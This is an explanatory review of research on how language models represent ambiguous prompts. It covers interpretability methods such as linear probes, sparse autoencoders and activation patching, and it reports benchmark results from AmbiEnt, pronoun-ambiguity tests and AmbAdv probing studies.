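# How language model activations represent ambiguous prompts and competing interpretations

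## What is an ambiguous prompt, and how are a model's activations read?

"The man saw the woman with the telescope" can mean that the man looked through a telescope or that the woman had one with her. A prompt is ambiguous when, like this sentence, it has more than one reading and the context does not show which one the writer meant. A language model, a program that continues text by predicting one piece after another, often replies as if there were only one reading.

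While producing a reply, a model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These provide evidence beyond the reply itself, and anyone who has the model's parameters can record them. Researchers have used these recordings to study whether a model's internal state differs between ambiguous and clear prompts, whether it represents both readings or only one, and why so little of this information appears in the answer. Most of them studied open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) with 70 million to 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

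### Kinds of ambiguity

The telescope sentence is syntactically ambiguous, meaning that the same words allow two grammatical structures. "With the telescope" can attach to the verb and name the instrument of seeing, which linguists call high attachment, or it can attach to "the woman", which they call low attachment. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two sentences of the same shape, in which the man sees the woman "with the dress" or "with his own eyes". Grammar allows both attachments in these sentences too, but a dress isn't an instrument for seeing and the woman can't have the man's eyes, so each has only one plausible reading. Karamolegkou and colleagues label sentences like the one with the dress unambiguous, while granting that an odd enough context, such as a telescope shaped like a dress, would bring the other reading back. Their label "ambiguous"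 therefore covers only sentences that are ambiguous to a reader with ordinary knowledge of the world, not every sentence with two parses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives standard examples of the other kinds. Lexical ambiguity comes from a word with several meanings, such as "bat", which can mean an animal or a club. Scope ambiguity leaves open which quantifier governs which. "Every woman squeezed a man" can mean that each woman squeezed a man, possibly a different one each time, or that they all squeezed the same man. Referential ambiguity leaves open whom or what an expression refers to. In "Everyone loves his mother", "his" may refer to each person in turn or to one particular man. Linguists still argue over whether some scope cases are ambiguities at all. A practical test for ambiguity is to look for a second sentence that follows from one reading but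 not the other. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bases its benchmark, AmbiEnt, on this test.

A prompt can also be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the answer depends on. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Where does the new Fallout game take place?", taken from an earlier dataset. No word in the question has two meanings, but the game is not specified. Philosophers of language would not call this ambiguity in the strict sense. Similarly, "I am going to visit my aunt" leaves open which side of the family she is on, but "aunt" has one meaning. Research on question answering mostly ignores the distinction, since both kinds of question have more than one correct answer. It may matter more for work on activations, because two meanings of "bat" could leave a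 trace at the word "bat", whereas a missing detail, such as a year, has no corresponding word in the prompt.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

A model can waver between two answers because the question has two readings, or because it lacks the fact. Cole and colleagues call these denotational and epistemic uncertainty, and they separate them with a sum over readings *d* of a question *q*:

P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) · P(d | q)

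P(d | q) is the probability of a reading d given the question q, and P(a | d) is the probability of an answer a given that reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If a model has both casts right and assigns equal probability to the two films, each name gets probability 0.5, and the split comes entirely from the ambiguity of the question. If the question instead names the 1967 film and the model is evenly split between Holloway and another actor, each name also gets 0.5, but the split comes from missing knowledge. More training on film casts would fix the second case but not the first, because facts about the films don't determine which one the user meant.

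Knowledge of the world can still rule readings out, as with the dress, and it can also add them. Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a given model can produce. For a model that has learned only about the 2016 film, the question has one answer. In their measurements, more capable models tended to produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest stayed well below the full number. So learning more can make a prompt *more* ambiguous for a model. If a researcher finds no trace of a second reading in a small model, the model may never have learned of it.

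Asking the model which of the two problems it has is unreliable. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models are bad at identifying the source of their uncertainty, tending to attribute it to an ambiguous query and seldom to their own lack of capacity.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in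 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step, leaving out normalisation, as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the state after that layer's attention has added its part. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value at a given token and layer is what researchers usually mean by an activation or hidden state. At the top of the stack the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

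For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) records 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each question, all at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything.

The choice of token matters because models that generate text pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "saw" is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to mention a telescope or a dress. The activations for those two sentences can first differ at the final noun, and can also differ at the full stop and the tokens after it.

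### Linear probes

The most common instrument is the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes one activation vector *h* and returns a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The product w·h multiplies each entry of *h* by a weight and adds up the results, *b* shifts the total, and the sigmoid function converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the model. To look for ambiguity, a researcher collects prompts labelled "ambiguous" or "clear", fits the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest. Scoring on held-out prompts is essential because a probe with 2,048 adjustable weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred training examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses the same formula for a different property, therefore divides the questions into five groups and scores each group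 with a probe fitted on the other four. Researchers often give the score as AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

A high score on held-out prompts means that a flat boundary in the space of activations separates the two groups, but the groups may differ in something other than ambiguity. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last prompt token predicts whether the model's code will pass its tests with an average score of 0.881. A predictor that uses only prompt length reaches 0.657. The activations do better than length, but without this comparison we couldn't tell how much of the 0.881 was due to length. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, which means training the probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on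 those, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

A high score also does not mean that the model uses what the probe finds. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer to predict the right answer from about 50 candidates, using only trials that the model had answered wrongly. In one setting the probe was right 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance, so the right answer could usually be read from the activations even though the model did not give it. A low score does not prove that the information is absent, since the activations may hold it in a form that no flat boundary can pick out.

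### Features, steering and patching

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels in advance. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Each entry is a feature with its own direction in the activations, and researchers describe it by looking at the texts on which it is most active. For example, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) reports a feature that responds to nouns in object position. Treating features as the model's own units assumes that the autoencoder has recovered the directions the model works with, not an arbitrary rotation of them. *Position* (2026), a critique of causal claims in this field, states this assumption explicitly.

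Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream during a run and watching the output. It can show that a direction is able to change behaviour, but not that the model normally uses the direction that way. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined a published feature that tracks unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small Google model. Strong steering along this feature makes the model decline to answer, but the behaviour barely changed when they set the feature to values it takes on ordinary prompts.

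Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. One could copy the vector at "dress" into the run on the telescope sentence, at the word "telescope", and check whether the model now interprets the woman as having the telescope. Patching the whole vector also copies unrelated information, such as the fact that the word was "dress", so careful experimenters swap only the component under study. Amnesic probing instead deletes the probe's direction from the activations and measures what gets worse. If nothing gets worse, the model may still have been using the information, because a second copy elsewhere can make up for the deleted one.

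### Three claims that come apart

"The model represents the ambiguity" can mean any of three things:

1. The activations mark the prompt as ambiguous. Something in them differs between the telescope sentence and the dress sentence, and the same difference separates other ambiguous prompts from clear ones.
2. The activations carry the separate readings. From the state after the telescope sentence one can recover both that the man may have used the telescope and that the woman may have had it.
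3. The model uses the mark or the readings when it answers. Change them, and the answer changes.

A model's activations can mark a sentence as ambiguous without representing its readings. The telescope sentence is a stock example in linguistics, and it may have appeared in the training data next to the word "ambiguous". Its activations could then resemble those of other textbook examples even if the model hasn't worked out either attachment. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that variants of the sentence clustered around the original whether they were ambiguous or clear, and they suspect that memorisation explains part of their models' behaviour.

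A model can also represent both readings without a linear probe being able to detect the ambiguity. For example, a model might have one direction for "the man used it" and another for "the woman had it", with strengths that always sum to one. Clear sentences would sit at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the telescope sentence at (0.5, 0.5). Because the ambiguous case lies on the straight line between the two clear ones, no flat boundary can separate it from both. A linear probe for "ambiguous" would therefore fail, even though the activations contain each reading at half strength.

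Both can be present even when the answer depends on neither. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the task does not require, and the same could be true of ambiguity.

Use depends on at least one of the other two, because a model cannot use what its activations do not contain. A model could ask "What do you mean?" because its activations mark the prompt as ambiguous, even if they represent no particular readings. A model without that mark could still divide its probability between two continuations because it represents two readings. Behaviour alone does not show that a model uses either one, since a model that answers every short prompt with a question would seem sensitive to ambiguity without depending on the mark or the readings.

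### Two senses of "superposition"

"Superposition" has two meanings in this literature. The more common one comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, but there are too few dimensions for all the directions to be at right angles to one another, so there is some interference between features. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in this sense as a hypothesis in large language models.

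The other sense is older and concerns meanings. Early word vectors gave each word a single vector whatever the sentence, so the meanings of an ambiguous word were unavoidably mixed. *sense2vec* (2015) describes this mixture as a superposition of the word's individual meanings, and *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) argues that the vector for "tie" is close to a weighted sum of vectors for the garment, the drawn match and the act of tying. A transformer computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so whether it holds several readings of an ambiguous prompt at once is an open question in each case, and "mixture of readings" is a safer name for this than "superposition". Neither sense implies the other. A network with dimensions to spare could hold both readings of the telescope sentence, while only one might be present in a network that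 packs thousands of features into a small space.

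## How well do models handle ambiguity in what they write?

When Liu and colleagues published AmbiEnt in 2023, benchmark builders usually left out ambiguous sentences, so there was little evidence on whether language models could recognise them. AmbiEnt consists of 1,645 pairs of English sentences in the format of natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Normally each pair has one correct label, but 35.2% of AmbiEnt's pairs have more than one, because different readings of a sentence can lead to different labels.

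In one example, the premise is "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis is "John and Anna are not a couple". If the premise means that they are married to each other, it contradicts the hypothesis. If it means only that each of them has a spouse, the hypothesis could be true or false, and the label is neutral. The pair therefore has two labels, neutral and contradiction, each with a rewrite of the premise that allows only one reading. The rewrite for neutral is "John and Anna are both married", and the rewrite for contradiction is "John and Anna are married to each other".

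With this design, annotators don't have to list everything a sentence could mean, which is often impractical. If one counts every possible order of quantifiers, 5% of the sentences in one well-known collection have at least 650,000 analyses. However, AmbiEnt doesn't capture ambiguity that makes no difference to the hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues collected 142 of the pairs by hand, taking some from linguistics textbooks and older datasets and writing others themselves. For the rest, they started with pairs from an older dataset on which two annotators had disagreed, and prompted InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, to write similar ones. This produced 104,071 candidates, which automatic filters cut to 16,826, partly by keeping those for which a small classifier predicted more than one possible label. Thirty-seven linguistics students then annotated 2,616 of these,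 with two students assigned to each pair. Liu and colleagues merged the two sets of annotations, sometimes adding a reading that both students had missed, and kept 1,503 pairs.

In a sample of 100 ambiguous pairs from AmbiEnt, the most common type of ambiguity was pragmatic (44.8%), where the literal meaning differs from what a speaker would normally convey. Lexical ambiguity made up 20.0%, and syntactic ambiguity, the type in the telescope sentence, only 8.6%. A model's AmbiEnt score therefore mostly reflects how it handles types of ambiguity other than attachment.

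### The three tests

Liu and colleagues tested six models on the ambiguous pairs. Three of the tests' scores are in the table below, all in percent.

| Model | Readings judged correct by people | True/false accuracy | Continuation ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 0.0 | 56.4 | 81.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | 10.0 | 55.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-3 | 2.0 | 57.8 | 75.7 |
| InstructGPT | 4.0 | 49.6 | 71.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 18.0 | 57.7 | not tested |
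| GPT-4 | 32.0 | 63.0 | not tested |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 32.8 |

**Generating the readings.** The prompt states that one of the two sentences is ambiguous, gives four solved examples and asks for two or three readings, with a label for the hypothesis under each. For 50 items per model, three crowdworkers judged whether each rewrite was a possible reading of the original and labelled the resulting pair themselves. A model got an item right only if the majority accepted all its rewrites and agreed with all its labels. GPT-4 got 32% of the items right. AmbiEnt's own rewrites reached 89.7% in a very similar check with nine workers.

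Even the 32% may overstate how well models identify ambiguity. "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" can mean that he ignores her in order to follow his dreams, or that following his dreams is what she advises. ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added "and therefore does follow his dreams" in one version and "and therefore does not follow his dreams" in the other. Each addition forces one of the readings, but a model could produce both just by affirming and denying the hypothesis, without identifying what is ambiguous.

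**Judging statements about the sentence.** Here the model sees only the ambiguous sentence and one rewrite at a time, and answers "True" or "False" to four statements:

- The sentence may mean this. (True)
- It does not necessarily mean this. (True)
- It cannot mean this. (False)
- It can only mean this. (False)

GPT-4 averaged 63.0% accuracy, but it judged all four statements correctly for only 2.5% of the rewrites, where random guessing would give 6.25%. Most of its errors were on the last statement, which it judged correctly 9.9% of the time. For 76% of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 agreed that the sentence may have either meaning, but also agreed, for each reading, that the sentence can *only* have that meaning.

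The models failed in different ways, which the averages don't show. LLaMA answered "True" to nearly everything, scoring 96.1% and 92.1% on the true statements and 11.8% and 19.9% on the false ones. FLAN-T5 usually accepted "may mean" and "can only mean" and rejected the other two, which would be correct if every rewrite were an exact paraphrase. It did this with whichever reading it was given, so it wasn't favoring one over the other. It seems instead to have failed to take the alternative into account.

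**Comparing continuations.** The last test asks the model no question about ambiguity. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Write *a* for the ambiguous sentence and *d* for a rewrite with only one reading. Liu and colleagues first had the model write 100 one-sentence continuations *c* of *d*. They then computed how much less probable those continuations become when *a* replaces *d* as the preceding text:

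D(d ‖ a) ≈ (1/100) Σ_c [log P(c | d) − log P(c | a)]

This test estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. If the model allows for both readings of "John and Anna are married", sentences that naturally follow "married to each other" and sentences that naturally follow "both married" should be fairly unsurprising after the original sentence.

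The test uses a distractor to define what counts as fairly unsurprising. The distractor is the ambiguous sentence with one noun replaced by another of the same category, such as "school" by "library". The model passes an item if the divergence is larger for the distractor than for every true reading. FLAN-T5 did best, passing 81.0% of the items, although it had produced no correct set of readings in the first test. Liu and colleagues could not run this test on ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary probabilities.

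### What the third test shows about the output distribution

A pass means that the model gives some probability to continuations of each reading, though not necessarily equal probability. Suppose the distribution after the ambiguous sentence is an exact mixture of the distributions after its two rewrites, with weight *w* on the first. Then P(c | a) is at least w · P(c | d) for every continuation c, where d is the first rewrite, so the divergence for that reading is at most −log w. For a reading with a weight of only 5%, the limit is about 3.0 in natural logarithms. Continuations about a library instead of a school could easily have a larger divergence than that. A model could therefore pass even if nineteen of every twenty continuations sampled from it followed the same reading.

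This may explain why Saparina and Lapata (2025) later reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. They conclude that a model's output distribution does not inherently capture ambiguity, since drawing several answers in parallel fails to recover the different readings. The two findings are compatible if the less favoured reading usually has a small but real probability, which is high enough for the continuation test but too low for the reading to appear in a handful of samples.

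Liu and colleagues name two weaknesses of the test. The distractor often changes the subject so much that the test is easy to pass. The rewrites also tend to be stiffer in style than the originals, as do their continuations, so some of the measured divergence comes from style rather than meaning. And since the test uses only output probabilities, it doesn't show how the activations encode the readings, or whether they encode them as separate readings at all.

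### AmbiEnt since 2023

GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but surprisingly few newer results can replace them. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a small subset of AmbiEnt with 62 ambiguous items and 62 clear ones. When the prompt told the models to answer "Ambiguous" if they found the question ambiguous, neither flagged any of the ambiguous items. When it told them to stop and consider whether they had enough context, Llama flagged one (1.6%) and GPT-4o flagged thirteen (21.0%). Both models did reasonably well on the inference task itself, with 68–74% correct on the clear items, but they mostly treated the ambiguous items as if they were clear.

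Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, got better results using newer models and a method with more steps, called ShaQ. A model first marks the phrases that could have several readings and writes three clarifying assumptions for each. It then answers the question five times under every combination of assumptions. ShaQ takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of all these answers pooled together and subtracts the average entropy within a single combination. For John and Anna, the answers might all be "contradiction" under one assumption and all "neutral" under another. The pooled answers would then vary while those under each assumption would not, so ShaQ would attribute all of the variation to the input. If the answers varied as much within each combination as in the pool, the difference would be near zero and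 the uncertainty would have some other source.

On 150 AmbiEnt items, half of them ambiguous, ShaQ separated ambiguous from clear pairs with an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-5.4 mini, 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But the pooled answers all come from prompts that already contain a clarification, so these scores measure whether a model can find readings that change the answer when a pipeline makes it look for them. Lee and colleagues also tested four measures of how much GPT-5.4 mini's answers vary across samples when it is given the plain pair, without a clarification. These scored between 0.57 and 0.59, so the model varied its answers only slightly more on ambiguous pairs than on clear ones.

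These are all small, cheap versions of their makers' models. No one appears to have published an AmbiEnt score for a flagship model of 2026, and the low scores from 2023 don't show how such a model would do. The nearest evidence comes from a different test. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each of a set of business problems and asked models to name their types. GPT-5.1 was right in 88% of its answers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 96%. However, the prompt listed the possible types and told the models to find exactly three ambiguities. The models therefore didn't have to notice an ambiguity that nobody had mentioned, which is the hard part, and the test couldn't show whether they would report ambiguities in a clear text.

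### Resolving a pronoun or noticing that it is ambiguous

False alarms matter because a model can reach a perfect detection score by calling everything ambiguous. The main experiment in *Correct-Detect* measures both detection and false alarms. It uses sentences from *AMBICOREF* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023), which were built in pairs that differ only in a verb or a short phrase. In "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian", most people take "she" to be Emily, but in "Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian", "she" could be either woman. The sentence templates draw on earlier psycholinguistic experiments, and Yuan and colleagues checked them by asking crowdworkers whom the pronoun referred to and how sure they were.

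Shore and colleagues gave 962 clear and 968 ambiguous sentences to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, each with a question such as "Who bored Brian?" They also varied the instructions. In the following table, "detect" is the percentage of ambiguous sentences that the model flagged, and "correct" is the percentage of clear sentences for which it named the intended person. The last column is their sum.

| Who answered | Instruction | Detect | Correct | Sum |
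|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Five options from "definitely A" to "definitely B" | 78 | 77 | 155 |
| GPT-4o | Question only | 23 | 88 | 111 |
| GPT-4o | Answer "Ambiguous" if you find it so | 83 | 42 | 125 |
| GPT-4o | Stop to consider whether the context is enough | 90 | 37 | 127 |
| GPT-4o | Wait, can the context resolve the ambiguity? | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Question only | 4 | 90 | 94 |
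| Llama 3.1 70B | Answer "Ambiguous" if you find it so | 6 | 86 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Think step by step | 75 | 43 | 118 |
| o3 | Answer "Ambiguous" if you find it so | 73 | 42 | 115 |

When given only the question, both models resolved nearly nine in ten of the clear pronouns but did not flag most of the ambiguous ones. Any wording that drew attention to ambiguity made GPT-4o flag far more of the ambiguous sentences, but also many of the clear ones. The effect was most extreme with the "wait" prompt, which presupposes an ambiguity. GPT-4o then detected 99.55% of the ambiguous sentences but named the right person in only 5% of the clear ones. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, showed the same trade-off.

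The sums help show whether a model can tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones or has only changed how often it flags sentences. A model that flagged sentences at random could not score above 100, because it would flag the same share of clear sentences as of ambiguous ones, and each clear sentence it flagged would count as an error. By that measure, the "wait" prompt mostly shifted GPT-4o from answering to flagging. Under the "stop" prompt, GPT-4o scored 127, so it distinguished the two kinds of sentence to some degree, though far less than the people, who scored 155. Llama's sums below 100 are harder to interpret, because mistakes about the pronoun also lower them.

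However, the scoring favored people, who could answer "probably Emily". Shore and colleagues counted this as a detection when the sentence was ambiguous, and as correct when the sentence was clear and Emily was the intended person. Someone who said "probably" every time and always picked the intended person would get full marks on both kinds of sentence. The models in the table had to choose between a name and "Ambiguous", except under the question-only prompt, which set no format.

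A separate run made a fairer comparison by giving GPT-4o and Llama the same five options as the people. GPT-4o picked the intended person, with or without a "probably", in 80% of the clear sentences, against 77% for people. But its answers hardly changed when the sentences became ambiguous. Three people gave identical answers to a clear sentence 21.6% of the time and to an ambiguous one 9.4% of the time, while three runs of GPT-4o agreed 43.5% and 40.4% of the time. So the gap between people and models is real, even if the 155 makes it look too large.

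The "clear" sentences vary in how clear they are. For sentences like "Daniel baked the boy a cake after he asked for one", only 68.3% of the crowdworkers' answers matched the intended reading. A model loses a point for calling such a sentence ambiguous, though a fair number of people may also find it ambiguous.

### Is AmbiEnt a sound yardstick?

The same difficulty applies to AmbiEnt, because someone has to decide which readings are plausible. The linguistics students proposed readings, and four of the paper's authors made the final decisions. When those four labelled the same 50 pairs, their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral. They also discarded cases that depended on vagueness, such as whether a man who is six feet tall is tall.

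The crowdworkers accepted 96.7% of the official rewrites as possible readings, but they also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, which Liu and colleagues made by machine-translating each sentence into Yoruba and back. Some distractors were faithful paraphrases and deserved acceptance. Even so, people are evidently quite willing to call a sentence a possible reading when shown it, so the 96.7% acceptance rate is weaker support for the rewrites than it appears.

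Annotated readings can also be wrong or redundant. Tang and colleagues took 96 of their 100 questions from AmbigQA, a widely used set of ambiguous and underspecified questions, and had to check and repair the annotations by hand to get reliable readings. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?" AmbigQA listed six rewrites. The answer to four of them was Jim Steinman, who wrote and produced the song, and the answer to the other two was Bonnie Tyler, who first recorded it. Tang and colleagues merged the six rewrites into two. A model that gave just those two readings would have missed four of the original six.

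A reading can be plausible but unlikely. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) give the example "She's from Boston", which hardly ever means Boston, Georgia. On AmbiEnt, GPT-3 scored 31.2% when they counted all readings equally and 41.7% when they counted only the reading that matched the label annotators had given before seeing any rewrites. Part of models' apparent failure to notice ambiguity is therefore a preference for the reading that people also prefer. This preference is often sensible in a chatbot, but it would be a serious fault in a tool that checks contracts or political claims for double meanings.

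Traditional scoring with a single label has a worse problem, because it makes ambiguity look like noise. When nine crowdworkers had to choose one label for the John and Anna example, five chose "neutral" and four chose "contradiction". A benchmark that kept the majority label would mark "contradiction" as an error, although all nine chose it once the premise said "married to each other". It would also give full marks to a model that answered "neutral" after considering only one reading. Across all the ambiguous pairs the workers labelled, agreement was 0.12 on the original sentences and 0.67 on the rewrites, so most of the disagreement came from the sentences, not the workers. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with a simulated user, deals with this by testing each query once for every reading. This turns 1,142 queries into 3,649 versions, so a model can't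 do well through a lucky guess about what one user meant.

Results still depend on the prompt's wording, so no single prompt measures a model's overall ability to notice ambiguity. GPT-4o went from 0 to 21% on the same AmbiEnt items because of one changed instruction, and from 23 to nearly 100% on the pronouns. Karamolegkou and colleagues, using other sentences, also found models unreliable when asked directly whether a sentence is ambiguous. The title of *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) suggests that a model may recognise an ambiguity when asked and still not act on it.

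Training can also change the scores a great deal. Saparina and Lapata asked models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family to list every reading of a request to a database, such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. On ambiguous requests, the version with 4 billion parameters found 22.5% of the valid answers and the version with 235 billion found 46.2%. They then trained the small model without showing it the readings, rewarding it for covering all the valid answers to ambiguous requests and for adding no spurious ones to clear requests. It then found 82.4%. On a different set of databases, without further training, it found 66.9%, against 20.5% for the original model. Some of that gain may come from better database code, but the small model was evidently capable of far more than its first answers showed,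 since its size and pretraining had not changed.

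## Can a probe tell an ambiguous sentence from a clear one?

Karamolegkou and colleagues asked four models whether sentences were ambiguous, and trained linear probes on the activations of two of them to detect ambiguity. On syntactic ambiguity, the models' own answers were around chance or worse, while the probes were right about 90% of the time. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, 2026) cites this as evidence that models encode ambiguity even when they can't use it. The strength of that evidence depends on how else the ambiguous sentences differ from the clear ones.

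### The AmbAdv sentences

The dataset, AmbAdv, starts from 40 ambiguous originals. Eight are syntactic, 16 are lexical ("Give me the bat!") and 16 are phonological, meaning pairs that sound alike, such as "I love you" and "Aisle of view". Karamolegkou and colleagues then created variants by changing words. In the syntactic sentences, using a synonym ("binoculars" for "telescope") or swapping the man and the woman keeps the ambiguity. Using a random word of the same category ("book") or a rhyming word ("gyroscope") should leave only one plausible reading. This produced 1,529 items, 671 of them labeled "ambiguous". The syntactic part is the largest, with 1,097 sentences, because the researchers changed the subject, the object and the final phrase, both separately and together.

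Three annotators labelled a random half of the dataset, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.91. Agreement was lower for the synonym sentences (about 0.84) than for the random and rhyming ones (about 0.98). Some of the synonyms are doubtful. "Microscope" and "phone" count as synonyms of "telescope", so "The man saw the woman with the microscope" is labelled ambiguous, although people don't normally use a microscope to look at someone.

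### What the models answered

The four models have about 7 billion parameters each. They received eight differently worded prompts, most of which included a direct question about whether the sentence was ambiguous. For the phonological items, the prompts contained both sentences of a pair and a question about the pair. The table gives the average accuracy, with AmbiEnt's premises for comparison.

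| Model | Syntactic | Lexical | Phonological | AmbiEnt premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.436 | 0.491 | 0.781 | 0.693 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 0.360 | 0.407 | 0.647 | 0.703 |
| Llama-3 | 0.462 | 0.360 | 0.697 | 0.636 |
| Gemma | 0.525 | 0.268 | 0.247 | 0.299 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the share of ambiguous items in each column. By the construction rules, 556 of the 1,097 syntactic sentences are ambiguous, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.507. In the other columns, clear items outnumber ambiguous ones, so the same model would score below 0.5. Gemma answered "yes" to nearly all syntactic and lexical items, which explains how it got the best syntactic score and the worst lexical one. Its lexical accuracy was exactly 0.267 on six of the eight prompts.

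Karamolegkou and colleagues see a bias towards "yes" in most of the models. Their published error rates for each type of exchange allow a closer look, since an error on a clear sentence is a "yes" and an error on an ambiguous sentence is a "no". Converted in this way, they give the percentage of syntactic sentences that each model called ambiguous:

| Model | Original (ambiguous) | Synonym (ambiguous) | Random word (clear) | Rhyme (clear) |
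|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 38 | 39 | 50 | 57 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 48 | 56 | 82 | 86 |
| Llama-3 | 70 | 74 | 79 | 87 |
| Gemma | 98 | 98 | 92 | 92 |

Qwen, Mistral and Llama classified the clear sentences as ambiguous more often than they did the ambiguous ones, which is why they scored below 0.5. A bias towards "yes" can't fully explain this, because a model that answered "yes" too often but at random would have similar percentages in all four columns and score about 0.5. The three models were evidently responding to some difference between the two groups, but in the opposite direction to the labels.

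The most likely difference is that many of the clear sentences are strange, such as "The vase saw the woman with the telescope". Karamolegkou and colleagues asked models for the two readings of 120 syntactic sentences. For one similar to the vase sentence, Qwen suggested that "Mug" might be a person's name, which gives a second reading, but not the kind the labels cover. For "The man saw the woman with the dress", Qwen proposed that she was wearing the dress or holding it. This is arguably correct, because "with" is vague here even though "with the dress" clearly describes the woman. Some of the models' answers therefore count as errors only because the labels use a narrower definition of "ambiguous".

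Only Qwen and Llama gave accurate pairs of readings, and only for the original and synonym sentences. In some cases, the wording of the question also affected accuracy more than the averages suggest. For example, Mistral's accuracy on the phonological pairs ranged from 0.177 with one prompt to 0.819 with another.

More recent results on questions point the same way. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B whether a question was ambiguous, and used the probability of "yes" as a score instead of the answer itself. They measured performance by AUROC, which a general lean towards "yes" doesn't lower. On two sets of text questions, the three models scored only between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.50 is chance.

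### What the probes found

Karamolegkou and colleagues probed Llama-3 and Gemma on 142 variants of the telescope sentence. They recorded the residual stream at every layer for five tokens: the first noun, the first verb, the last noun, the final punctuation mark and the last token of the whole prompt, from which the model produces its answer. They fitted a logistic regression for each token and layer on a random 80% of the sentences, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this five times.

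| Token | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| First noun, first verb | 0.6–0.7 |
| Last noun, final punctuation | 0.9 or more from layer 5 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.85–0.90 from layer 12 |

In the appendix, probes on the last noun at layer 6 had an accuracy of 0.83 for Llama-3 and 0.93 for Gemma. At the same layer, probes on the last token of the prompt scored 0.45 for Llama-3 and 0.55 for Gemma, about what guessing would give. At layer 0, before any information has moved between tokens, the probes could not decode the label at any position.

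This order suggests that the signal forms at "telescope" and then moves to the last token of the prompt. At first, the vector at "telescope" represents only that word. Over the next few layers, attention adds information about the subject, verb and object, and by about layer 5 the vector reflects how the sentence fits together. The last token has to get this information from earlier positions, so the signal appears there only after further layers of attention, and by layer 12 it is available for the model to use in its answer.

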